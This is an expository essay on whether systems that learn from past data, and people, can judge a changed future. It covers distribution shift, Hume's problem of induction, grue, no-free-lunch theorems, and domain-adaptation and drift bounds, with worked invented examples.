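# Whether Learning from the Past Can Support Judgement about a Different Future

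## The question and the terms it needs

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules written by hand. Hospitals use learned systems to warn of sepsis, lenders use them to approve loans, and the language models behind chatbots are learned systems too. All of their data comes from the past. Computer scientists, psychologists, management scholars and philosophers disagree about whether such a program can judge a future unlike that past, partly because they use the same words for different questions.

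*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, an opinion column in the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM, states the objection plainly. It argues that a learned system's outputs are a function of its inputs, which are past data, so the system is "necessarily always backward looking". Such a system may do very well while conditions hold, but it has no mechanism for predicting far beyond its data. People can disbelieve the data, form a theory and run an experiment to get new data, a contrast that Felin and Holweg (2024) develop at length in *Theory Is All You Need*. The objection is older than chatbots. Quillette's *The Case Against the Case Against AI* (2022) credits the writers Erik Larson and Nassim Taleb with the point that any model which generalises from past cases seems to work until conditions change, and applies it to autonomous weapons, whose mistakes nobody can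 undo.

The reply is that people's hunches also come from what they have seen. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Be Able to Replace Us?*, the rabbi Michael Abraham applies this reply to moral decisions. A machine that has learned from cases with known right answers may well err in a new case whose answer does not follow from any of them. But if a person's moral sense also comes from accumulated experience, the person would err in the new case too, and the machine's error would not show that machines are inferior. Abraham does not commit himself to that premise. People may have moral principles built into them, or may choose their principles freely, and then they could judge rightly where the machine fails. If the premise is true, the objection counts against both people and machines or against neither, but this gives no reason to trust a machine in a changed world.

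### Three questions that people run together

One question, which philosophers trace to David Hume, is whether anyone has good reason to expect the future to resemble the past. If the answer were no, neither the doctor's experience nor the machine's could support a judgement about the future, so that answer would give no reason to prefer one to the other.

Whether learned systems get worse when conditions change is a separate, empirical question. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses demographic records to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and for 61% in Maryland.

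Figures about the machine alone cannot show whether people do better under the same change. A score of 61% is poor if an economist who knew only West Virginia would have scored 68% in Maryland, but good if the economist would have scored 55%.

The column in Communications of the ACM does compare people with language models, using puzzles that people solved easily and the models got wrong. In one, a few letters of the alphabet had changed places and the solver had to continue a sequence. This is the right sort of evidence for a claim about people and machines, but it goes out of date quickly. The column also reported that humans did far better than any algorithm on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of hidden puzzles. Language models have since made large gains on the first version of that test, and the column qualifies its verdict with "at least for now". Because results can change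 like this, failures in one year cannot show that models "necessarily" fail.

### Training, the cutoff and current information

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Felin and Holweg describe how one is built: engineers gather text from the internet and other public sources, and software splits it into tokens, units of roughly one word, and converts the tokens into numbers. Felin and Holweg estimate that the latest models of early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading 150 words a minute, without sleep, over 164,000 years to read. Training is a very long series of small corrections. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to make the actual next token more probable. After training,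 the weights ordinarily stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The training data contains nothing from after a date called the training cutoff.

However, a model's answer depends on more than its weights. *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, an essay that questions whether neural networks can go beyond recombination, also lists the design of the network, the inputs for the particular run and sometimes a random number generator. In October, a model with a January training cutoff can read a patient's current chart or a table of the week's admissions, and its answer will vary with what they contain. *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* relies on the same distinction between weights and inputs. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, can change the answer without changing the weights, whereas the further training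 that developers use to instil values changes the weights.

So the model's weights are backward looking, but its input need not be. A narrower form of the objection still applies, because the weights determine how the model interprets this morning's chart, and they reflect how charts and illnesses were related before the cutoff. A doctor who qualified in 1995 is in a similar position when reading today's chart, but the doctor keeps learning from each patient. A model with fixed weights does so only while the relevant text stays in its input.

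### Judgement and intuition

"Judgement" covers two activities that are easy to confuse. Predictive judgement, a term that the column in Communications of the ACM takes from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, means estimating an outcome from past data, such as whether a job candidate will succeed or a payment is fraudulent. Later events show whether the estimate was right. Abraham's discussion of the choice between freedom and equality concerns value judgement, which later events do not show to be right or wrong. Researchers can score predictive judgement and compare people with machines on it, but applying those scores to value judgement requires a further argument.

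Intuition is judgement that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the cues that produced it. For example, a firefighter may feel that a house is dangerous but be unable to say why. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition of patterns stored in memory, and the reply depends on this account. The paper also describes intuitions that come from simplifying rules of thumb rather than specific experience, so the reply fits some hunches better than others.

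On their account, skilled intuition needs a high-validity environment, meaning one whose cues are stably related to outcomes, and enough opportunity to learn those cues. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse. Public information about a share probably gives no useful sign of its future price, because traders would already have acted on it. The same condition applies to learned systems, which also need cues that stay related to outcomes in the same way.

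### How a distribution shifts

A distribution describes how often each kind of case, and each outcome for it, occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a learner was trained on and the one it later encounters. If X is what the learner observes about a case and Y is the outcome, the distribution has two parts: P(X), the mix of cases, and P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the case. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. In concept drift, sometimes called concept shift or outcome shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the chances of each outcome are different for the same case.

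In an invented example, a clinic uses a diagnostic rule, learned from past records, that is right for 95% of young patients and 70% of old ones. Young patients make up 80% of the total, so the rule's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. Then a retirement village opens nearby, and the mix changes to 40% young and 60% old. Accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. The error rate doubles, even though symptoms indicate the same illnesses as before and the rule is still as accurate for each age group. Only the proportions of the groups have changed, so this is the type of covariate shift that *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift.

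Concept drift occurs if a new disease appears with the same symptoms as an old one. The rule still predicts the old disease and is often wrong, so its accuracy drops to 90% for young people and 40% for old people.

| Accuracy of the rule (invented figures) | 80% young, 20% old | 40% young, 60% old |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new disease | 90% | 80% |
| After the new disease | 80% | 60% |

Either change alone brings accuracy down to 80%, so a manager who sees only that figure cannot tell which has happened. Together they cost 30 points and not 20, because the disease does most damage in the group that has grown. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the general bookkeeping. Let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be the average error on cases of type x before and after the change, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and the new mix. Then

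E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

The bracketed expression is the part of the rise in error due to covariate shift, and the last term is the part due to the changed relation. In the clinic example, error rises from 10% to 40%. The change in the mix accounts for 10 of those 30 points, and the change in the disease accounts for the other 20.

The right remedy depends on the cause. After the retirement village opens, the old records are still true, and the clinic can refit its rule with more weight on its elderly patients, though this helps only if the records contain something about them that the first rule missed. After the new disease arrives, the relation between symptoms and outcomes in the old records no longer holds. Cai and colleagues recommend either collecting fresh outcomes or finding a further observation that makes the relation stable again. In the clinic, a swab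 that distinguishes the two diseases would be enough. The concept drift was thus partly a result of what the clinic recorded, since the relation might not have changed if the records had included swab results as well as symptoms.

Some changes in the relation are also fairly easy to handle. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that influenza accounts for 10% of patients in summer and 50% in February, and that fever accompanies 80% of influenza cases and 20% of other complaints. A patient with fever then has a 31% probability of influenza in summer and 80% in February, although influenza causes fever equally often in both seasons. This is label shift, in which the outcomes change in frequency while each outcome keeps its typical signs. Anyone who knows the new frequency can correct the old estimate with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. The same paper calls concept shift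 hard to adapt to in general, because the relation has changed in an unknown way. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) points out that these forms rarely occur alone in practice.

### A new case, a new kind of case and a new rule

Communications of the ACM explains "out of distribution" as "data the AI has not encountered before". Taken literally, this covers every patient who walks into the clinic, because none of them is in the records. Yet the rule was right for 90% of them. There are at least three degrees of novelty, and the strength of the objection is different for each.

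A new case is one that a learned system has not seen before but whose kind is familiar, such as another elderly patient with a fever. Learned systems exist to handle new cases. If the mix of cases changes, average accuracy can fall even when no individual case is more unusual than before.

A new kind of case, such as the clinic's first newborn, lies outside what the learner has seen. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A drawn cat is still a cat, so the relation holds, but the program must extrapolate, that is, predict for cases beyond the range of its training cases. Two rules can agree on every photograph and disagree on the cartoons, so the photographs cannot show which is right. Which rule the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever leads it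 to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. People have such biases too, and theirs may be better. *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal*, a forum post mostly hostile to the objection, takes this possibility seriously and notes that humans manage atomic physics, for which no ancestral environment can have prepared them.

A new rule means that familiar cases have different outcomes, as after the arrival of the new disease. Relying on past learning then leads to wrong answers held as confidently as before, which is worse than having no answer. The objection is strongest here, but so is the reply, because a doctor with thirty years' experience of the old disease may be just as wrong. Kahneman and Klein observe that physicians occasionally face diagnostic problems that are entirely new to them, and count the ability to recognise a situation as anomalous among the marks of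 real expertise. If people have an advantage when the rule changes, it may be that they notice something has changed before they know what the new rule is.

Cai and colleagues attribute a fall in accuracy to nearly the same causes: more of the hard but familiar cases, a changed relation, and cases that were rare or absent in training. They concede that the border between familiar and rare is somewhat arbitrary. They also point out that one can compare the old relation with the new only for cases that occur in both periods, which rules out the newborn.

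### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish whether the objection has any force that does not apply equally to people, but not how often people or machine learners fail. Mathematics can establish how much worse a learner may perform if the change stays within stated limits, but whether the change in a real clinic stays within those limits has to be found by observation.

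Studies of infants, animals and experts test the reply's premise. For example, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* proposes that a newborn's visual system gradually fits itself to the data of its surroundings. If so, this supports the premise for vision, but offers less support for it in the case of an investor's hunch about a company. Case histories of people who went against the data and were right show that this can happen, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often, because few people write about those who went against the data and were wrong.

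In an experiment, the researcher chooses whether the mix or the relation changes and can therefore identify the cause of a failure, but the task is artificial. In field records, the stakes and the changes are real, but several shifts usually happen at once. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) warns that the true shift cannot be measured from a finite sample, so its own measures of each kind of shift give no direct evidence of what caused a drop in performance. Similar averages can also hide serious harm to one group of patients, as Singh and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. A common design for records that span many years, which Holzinger and Colletti use, is to train a model on everything up to one date, test it on each period before and after that date, then move the date forward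 and repeat. This shows how fast accuracy falls as the time since the cutoff grows, but not why it falls.

Forecasting contests give the most direct evidence on whether people predict better than machines, because both answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Their weakness is that in a quiet year most of the questions will be new cases of a familiar kind, and a forecaster can win on those without showing any ability to predict a year in which the rules change.

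## Philosophical arguments about reasoning from the past

### Hume's circle

The complaint that a learned system only looks backwards is an instance of an older puzzle about people. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), took bread as his example. Bread has nourished him before, so he expects the next loaf to do the same. Yet nothing in a loaf's colour or texture shows that it will nourish anyone. The expectation comes entirely from earlier loaves, and Hume asks what argument leads from them to this one. His reasoning has five steps:

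1. The inference assumes that cases nobody has observed resemble the cases people have observed. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle.
2. Only two kinds of argument could support it: demonstration, as in geometry, and argument from experience.
3. Demonstration cannot, because it proves only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Something could fall from the clouds, look exactly like snow and taste of salt.
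4. Experience cannot either, because every argument from experience already takes the assumption for granted. To use one here is to go in a circle.
5. So no argument supports the assumption, and none supports the inference about the loaf.

Bertrand Russell argued in 1912, in a chapter called *On Induction* that Standard Ebooks has republished, that the past success of learning from experience cannot show that it will keep working. Every past day was once in the future, so people have experience of what he calls past futures. They have no experience of future futures, and whether the two are alike is the point at issue. Some philosophers reply that defending induction by its past success is circular but harmless, because the argument uses induction as a rule, not as a premise. Henderson explains that absurd rules can be defended in the same way. Someone who always expects the opposite of what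 has usually happened will note that this policy has usually failed, and will conclude by the same policy that it is about to succeed.

The philosophers Donald Williams and David Stove argued that because most large samples closely match the population they come from, any given large sample probably matches its population. Critics object that the argument works only for a random sample. Defenders answer that we need not know the sample is random, provided we have no particular reason to doubt that it is. But with forecasts, there is always such a reason. If the population includes next year's patients, last year's records are not a random draw from it, since none of next year's patients had any chance of being in them.

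Hume thought people learn from experience by custom, a habit of mind that repetition produces without any reasoning. He did not want them to stop, but scholars still disagree about whether he meant to call the habit unjustified or only to describe it. On either reading, his account of human expectation is close to what critics now say about machine learning systems.

### A regularity that ends

Russell gives the standard example of a habitual expectation that fails. A man who has fed a chicken every day of its life one morning wrings its neck instead. By that morning, the chicken had all the evidence its own life could provide that it would be fed, and more than it had on any earlier day.

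But no law of nature changed that day. Farmers had always killed chickens, and a bird with records of earlier flocks could have learned by ordinary induction what happens to chickens of a certain age. Russell makes a similar point about physics. "Unsupported bodies fall" has exceptions, such as balloons, but the laws of motion and gravitation explain both the falling stone and the rising balloon. A regularity that fails may therefore depend on another that still holds. The chicken experienced concept drift, but the relation might have been stable if the chicken had also taken its own age into account, as with the swab in the clinic.

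This helps only those who have found the deeper regularity, and Russell warns that nobody can be sure of having found a law without exceptions. He also argues that a prediction can turn out wrong through bad luck even when the reasoning behind it was good. Someone who has seen many white swans and no others reasons soundly in expecting the next one to be white, even though black swans exist, because a probability is relative to the evidence available. It is fair to judge models by the same standard. A model that fails when a new disease arrives may still have made the best prediction possible from its records.

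### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that accepting Hume's assumption that the future will resemble the past settles almost nothing about what to predict. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green if observed before a certain time, and blue otherwise. If that time is the start of 2030, and jewellers have already examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green, then those emeralds are all grue as well.

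| Hypothesis | Emeralds examined before 2030 | An emerald first examined in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | Green | Green |
| All emeralds are grue | Green | Blue |

The thousand emeralds fit both hypotheses. A jeweller who projects "green" and one who projects "grue" both expect the future to resemble the past, but they predict different colours for the next stone.

The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to rule the word out. Someone who grew up with "grue" and a partner word "bleen" (blue if observed before 2030, green otherwise) would need a date to define "green", as grue if observed before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Which word looks artificial depends on which words one learned first. Hypotheses that contain a date can also be true. In the clinic, "these symptoms mean the old disease until March and the new one afterwards" would have seemed contrived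 in February, but it was true.

In Henderson's more everyday example, having been under 40 on every birthday so far gives a person no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next. The future resembles the past in some respects and not in others, so the claim that it resembles the past has no content until someone says which respects are meant. For the same reason, criticizing a learned system for assuming that the future will be like the past is useful only when the critic specifies what the system expects to stay the same and gives a reason to expect it to change.

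### No free lunch, with four mushrooms

Machine learning has a formal counterpart to these puzzles. Suppose mushrooms are brown or red and plain or spotted, and each of the four kinds is either safe or poisonous. A learner knows whether three of the kinds are safe and has to guess whether the fourth is.

| Kind of mushroom | What the learner knows | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, plain | Safe | Safe | Safe |
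| Brown, spotted | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Red, plain | Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Red, spotted | Nothing | Poisonous | Safe |

Most people would guess that red means poisonous, which is right only in World 1. A learner that bets against every pattern would guess "safe", which is right only in World 2. If the two worlds count equally, each learner is right half the time.

The result does not depend on these particular labels. The three known kinds can have eight combinations of labels, and each combination leaves two possible worlds, which makes 16 worlds in all. A learner here is any rule that gives a guess for each of the eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible learners. For each combination a learner's guess is right in one of the two remaining worlds, so every learner is right in exactly 8 worlds out of 16:

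(1/16) × Σ error(A, w) = 1/2 for every learner A,

where the sum runs over all worlds w, and the error is 1 for a wrong guess about the unseen mushroom and 0 for a right one.

Predictions over time behave in the same way. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine guessing each morning for three days whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 ways of guessing. Each way gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one history.

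In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem. It states that for any two learning algorithms, there are as many possible worlds in which the first does better on unseen cases as there are worlds in which the second does. His example is cross-validation, a standard method that tests candidate learners on data held back from training and picks the one with the fewest errors. Averaged over all possible worlds, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the learner with the most errors.

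This form of the theorem applies to guesses that are simply right or wrong. Wolpert notes that the equality fails for some other ways of scoring, such as squared error, as the mushroom example shows. A learner that gives a 50% probability of poison has a squared error of 0.25 in both worlds. A learner that is certain has an error of 0 in one world and 1 in the other, an average of 0.5. The cautious learner therefore scores better on average even when nothing can be learned. This matters because forecasting contests often use squared error, in the form of the Brier score. But the cautious learner's advantage comes from hedging, which it could do equally well without knowing about the three known mushrooms.

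### Why some learners still do better in this world

Counting all worlds equally makes all learners do equally badly. It amounts to assuming that, given the three known mushrooms, the fourth is as likely to be safe as poisonous, whatever the others are like. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who called this the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible. With different weights, the learners no longer tie. For example, if colour is usually a guide to poison, so that World 1 has a probability of 90%, the ordinary learner is right 90% of the time and the perverse one 10%.

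Wolpert wrote that his result did not make all algorithms equivalent in practice, because possibilities do not all carry equal weight in the real world. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, he concluded that anyone who uses such an algorithm in the real world is relying on an assumption about the physical universe. In his view, people who trust an algorithm must justify that trust by showing that the universe suits it.

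Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, since Wolpert has given no good reason for weighting all worlds equally either. That seems right, but it leaves both parties without a proof. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) tries to go further, arguing that one can prove induction works given a preference for simple theories and a general bias towards structured worlds, and that the opposite conclusion contradicts experience. This is a good reason for using learning algorithms, but it fails as an answer to Hume because the experience it appeals to is all in the past.

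A weaker result holds without any assumption about weights. For every learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Each such learner therefore needs an inductive bias that suits it to some situations and not to others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms do not work from data alone. The user also supplies a model, which is a set of candidate rules. The mathematics then guarantees good performance relative to that set. The value of this guarantee depends on how good the user's reasons are for choosing the set. For the mushrooms, the set might be "colour decides" and "spots decide". The known cases rule out spots, so colour decides and the fourth mushroom must be poisonous.

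### Reichenbach's bet

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and tried to show only that induction will succeed if any method can. Henderson recounts that he compared induction to an operation that a doctor does not know will save a patient, but knows is the only thing that could. If an event has occurred m times in n observations, Reichenbach's rule is to bet that its long-run frequency is m/n, and to revise the bet after each new observation. If the frequency settles down to a limit, these estimates will eventually get as close to it as anyone likes and stay that close. If the frequency never settles, no method can find a limit, because there isn't one.

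Reichenbach's guarantee holds, but it sets no limit on how long his rule may take to approach the true long-run rate. If a pump works 1,000 times in a row and then breaks for good, its long-run rate of success is zero. Reichenbach's rule still puts the rate at 50% after the first 1,000 failures, and needs 9,000 failures to bring it down to 10% and 99,000 to reach 1%. A rule that used only the latest 100 observations would detect the break far sooner, but it lacks the guarantee because its estimate could keep fluctuating forever even in a stable world. Critics also point out that infinitely many rules share the guarantee, since any correction can be added to m/n, however silly, provided that it shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. The comparison with the operation also assumes that trying is better than doing nothing, which depends on how harmful a wrong prediction would be.

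Reichenbach had a good answer to the objection that a soothsayer might foresee events without using induction. If one could, we would discover this by induction from the soothsayer's record. Gerhard Schurz later built on this idea by developing a method that weights rival predictors by their past success. The answer also applies to human hunches, since if people can sense change in a way that does not come from experience, this should be evident from their record.

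### Norton's local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, denies that induction rests on any general principle. In his material theory of induction, particular facts about a subject license particular inferences. Russell's earlier example of the swans illustrates the idea. Someone who knows that colour varies widely within many animal species has reason to doubt that more swans will be white just because the observed ones were, but this knowledge has no bearing on inferences about the melting point of copper.

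If Norton is right, Hume overlooked that every inductive inference can assume something without all of them assuming the same thing. Their justification then forms a chain rather than a circle, because each local fact is supported by other inferences, which depend on further facts. Henderson reports that philosophers disagree about whether this is any better. Norton thinks the chain ends harmlessly, while Elliott Sober thinks it leads back to scepticism. Samir Okasha suggests only that an endless regress may be less bad than a vicious circle. Other critics doubt that anyone can do without general rules.

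The theory gives good practical advice even if it doesn't solve Hume's problem. The clinic's rule depended on the local fact that only one disease in the area produced those symptoms. Anyone who knows this can ask whether it is still true. The program was fitted to symptoms and diagnoses, and the fact may not appear anywhere in its data. A doctor may know it from talking to colleagues, but that advantage is a piece of information that somebody could also type into a language model's input.

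### Quine and the sense of similarity

Goodman left open why everyone projects "green" and nobody projects "grue". The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, held that all reasonable expectation depends on circumstances resembling earlier ones, and therefore on a sense of which things are alike. He argued that part of this sense must be inborn, because no creature could form a habit if all stimuli seemed equally alike. An encyclopedia article, *Natural kind*, quotes his example of an animal that, after being rewarded for responding to a red circle, responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle.

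Quine used natural selection to explain why our inborn sense of similarity should fit the world. In a passage quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), on the blog Evolving Thoughts, he presumes that evolution produced this sense, in so far as it fits the regularities of nature and makes our simplest predictions reasonably successful. Creatures that grouped things badly would have made bad predictions and left fewer descendants.

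How much people are born expecting is a question for experiments. But if Quine is right that natural selection shaped our inborn sense of which things belong together, that sense also comes from past data, because it reflects which groupings helped our ancestors. The species acquired it through experience, even though an individual may have it before any. This matters for the argument about machines because people often cite built-in expectations to deny that human judgement comes from the past. If selection produced those expectations, they do not quite support that denial.

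Past selection alone is not evidence of future success, as "grue" shows. Ancestors who expected green things to turn blue in 2030 would, until then, have picked the same fruit as everyone else and raised as many children, so selection could not have removed them. It could have removed creatures that expected the change at any of many earlier dates. But anyone who concludes from this that no change will come at a later date is reasoning from past futures to future futures, as Russell put it. The theory of evolution also rests on fossils, breeding records and other evidence from the past, so it cannot support induction independently.

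Natural selection provides a conditional reason to trust our sense of similarity. If the world stays the same in the respects that mattered to survival, such as how solid objects move and what fire does to skin, then a sense of similarity tuned to those respects is a very good bias to start with. This reason does not extend to share prices or new viruses, because no ancestor's survival depended on predicting share prices and nobody had encountered the viruses. Learned systems have a rough equivalent. Engineers keep the network designs that did well on earlier problems and drop the rest, so a new model also starts with a bias shaped by past success. That bias may be worse than the human one for handling objects but better for reading ten thousand charts.

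Quine thought that people could revise their inherited standards of similarity as they matured, eventually basing them on scientific theory rather than appearance. Biologists, for example, group whales with mammals even though whales look like fish. People can thus correct their own bias, and how well machines can do so is an empirical question.

### Where a difference could come from

Hume applied his argument to anyone who learns from experience, explicitly including infants and animals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the no-free-lunch theorem concerns fixed rules for getting from data to conclusions, and does not clearly cover human reasoning, which may involve informal factors that no such rule captures. Any exception for intuition is narrow, because in the mushroom example it makes no difference how someone arrives at a guess. A forager's hunch about the red spotted mushroom,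 like a program's guess, is right in one world and wrong in the other. The hunch can beat the average only if something connects it with the truth about that mushroom, such as a smell that the table leaves out, and then the forager has more information than the program.

These arguments therefore cannot give a reason to prefer people to machines or machines to people, and they do not show that the two are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot in which, for every learner of a certain kind, another does well in all the same situations and in some others too. No learner of that kind is the best, but some are plainly better than others. So a person's inductive bias could be better or worse than a given program's across every situation that a hospital will ever face, and philosophical arguments cannot establish which.

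Learners can differ in whether they are able to test their conjectures, as well as in their biases and information. Karl Popper accepted that Hume's problem has no solution and argued that science can manage without induction, by making bold conjectures and trying to refute them. Felin and Holweg admire something close to this in human reasoning. Henderson gives the usual objection, that many conjectures survive at once and a person who has to act needs some reason to prefer one of them. For example, in 2029 no examination of emeralds will have refuted either "green" or "grue". Testing still has great value when the learner can choose what to examine. Someone who runs a laboratory assay on the red spotted mushroom no longer has to guess about it, and doesn't need a theory of induction to read the result. Applying that result to next year's mushrooms is another induction, though over a shorter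 gap. Programs can also test, and one with permission to order a swab is better able to check its diagnosis than a doctor who has to decide from the chart alone.

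## What mathematics guarantees when conditions change

The philosophical arguments do not settle how large a learner's errors can become when the world changes only somewhat. Mathematicians typically prove that if some feature of the world stays the same, or changes by no more than a given amount, a learner's error stays below a given figure. These theorems apply to any procedure that turns records into predictions, whether a program or a person carries it out.

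### A bound for one move from old data to new

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that an engineer trains on the mail of current users and then adapts for a new user. The engineer has plenty of old messages with correct labels, but few or none of the new user's messages have labels. The paper proves that

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × divergence + λ.

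The learner chooses its rule from a fixed set, such as all rules that add up weighted word counts and compare the total with a threshold. Any two rules in the set disagree about some share of the old messages and some share of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of rules. λ is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new messages that any single rule in the set achieves.

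If the filter is wrong about 5% of old messages, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 2%, then the filter is wrong about at most 17% of new messages. To see why, suppose the rule with the smallest total error is wrong about 1% of old messages and 1% of new ones. Whenever the filter and this rule disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 6% of old messages. That rate can rise by at most half the divergence, so they disagree on at most 16% of new messages. The filter is wrong about a new message only if it disagrees with the rule or the rule is also wrong, so its error rate is at most 16% + 1% = 17%.

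Suppose that every outcome flips while the inputs stay the same, so the divergence is 0. A rule that was wrong 30% of the time is now wrong 70% of the time. Every rule's old and new error rates add up to 100%, so λ is 100%. For a rule with no errors on the old data, the bound is 0 + 0 + 100%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that even a divergence of zero may not be enough for a rule to work under new conditions.

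An engineer can estimate the divergence without knowing any outcomes, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more often the classifier fails, the smaller the estimate. Because the estimate comes from samples, the full theorem adds an allowance for chance, which can be very large. Suppose the filter uses nine word counts, which gives its set of rules a VC dimension of 10. The VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, is the largest number of cases that a set of rules can label in every possible way. With 10,000 old messages, 10,000 new ones and 95% confidence, the allowance is 57 percentage points. With a million of each, it is still about 7. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what the new error depends on than for calculating it.

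Past data alone cannot determine λ, because part of it is an error rate on outcomes that nobody has seen yet. With spam, Ben-David and colleagues rely on users generally agreeing about what spam is. That agreement is a local fact of the kind Norton had in mind, and it needs its own evidence. λ also depends on what the records contain. No rule based on symptoms alone could do well both before and after the new disease reached the clinic, but a rule that also used the swab could. Adding rules to the set can therefore lower λ, but it also adds pairs of rules that might disagree, so the divergence may rise.

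Here, at least one rule in the set must work both before and after the change, though the learner need not know which one.

A few outcomes from the new period help a good deal, because the learner can minimise a weighted average of the two error rates, with weight α on the new data and 1 − α on the old. This average differs from the true error in the new period by at most (1 − α)(½ × divergence + λ), which in the example is 12 percentage points when α is 0 and 6 when α is one half. But a high α makes the result depend heavily on a small, noisy sample. When Ben-David and colleagues tested the method on classifying texts as positive or negative, intermediate weights did better than using only old data, only new data or equal weights for every record.

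### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: that the old and new inputs are similar, that some rule does well on both, and that the relation between case and outcome is unchanged, as in covariate shift. Without outcomes from the new period, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed if either of the first two assumptions fails, even when the other two hold.

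Learning can fail even when the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed. Suppose a clinic's records cover only patients with even birth dates, and all its new patients have odd ones. Rules that ignore birth dates cannot tell the two groups apart. The relation is formally unchanged, because no case occurs in both groups and so none has a different outcome from before. Yet every outcome in the odd group could be the reverse of what the records suggest. Nobody expects birth dates to matter in this way, but that expectation is knowledge about the world and is not part of the definition of covariate shift.

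Ben David and colleagues also proved that reweighting, the usual remedy for covariate shift, can make results worse. Reweighting gives more weight to the old records that resemble the new cases. Two tasks can look identical to the learner, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. So when the clinic gives its elderly patients more weight after the retirement village opens, it is relying on an assumption that its data can't confirm.

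Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new data are related, the number of records a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible cases grows. In some settings, though, most of those records can be new cases whose outcomes aren't yet known, which are often much easier to get. In such settings, a hospital can provably benefit from this month's charts before anyone knows this month's diagnoses.

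### How much of the past to keep

These theorems assume a single change between two periods of stable conditions. Often conditions change slightly all the time, and the learner has to decide how far back to draw data from.

Suppose each record is some average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the average rises by Δ from each record to the next. Someone estimates the current average from the last n records. Noise contributes an error of about 1/√n, which shrinks as n grows. But the records are on average about n/2 steps old, so the estimate also lags behind by about Δn/2. The total error is roughly

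1/√n + Δn/2.

Its derivative, −1/(2n^(3/2)) + Δ/2, is zero at n = Δ^(−2/3), where the total is lowest and equals 1.5 × Δ^(1/3).

| Records used | Error from noise | Total error, Δ = 0.001 | Total error, Δ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | **0.30** |
| 100 | 0.10 | **0.15** | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 4.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 40.01 |

With the slower drift, 10,000 records give an estimate more than thirty times as far off as 100 records do. A doctor who gives equal weight to thirty years of patients may make the same mistake. Choosing the right window reduces the error, but even the best achievable error doubles when the drift is eight times as fast. Steady drift in one direction is the hardest case, because the errors from old records would partly cancel if the average moved up and down.

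The same exponents appear in theorems about learning rules rather than estimating averages. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, summarise earlier results in which the distribution changes by at most Δ between consecutive records. Learning from the last r records gives an error of order √(ν/r) from noise and rΔ from drift, where ν is the VC dimension of the set of rules. The best window again scales as Δ^(−2/3), and the error scales as (νΔ)^(1/3). In general, no learner can improve on that order.

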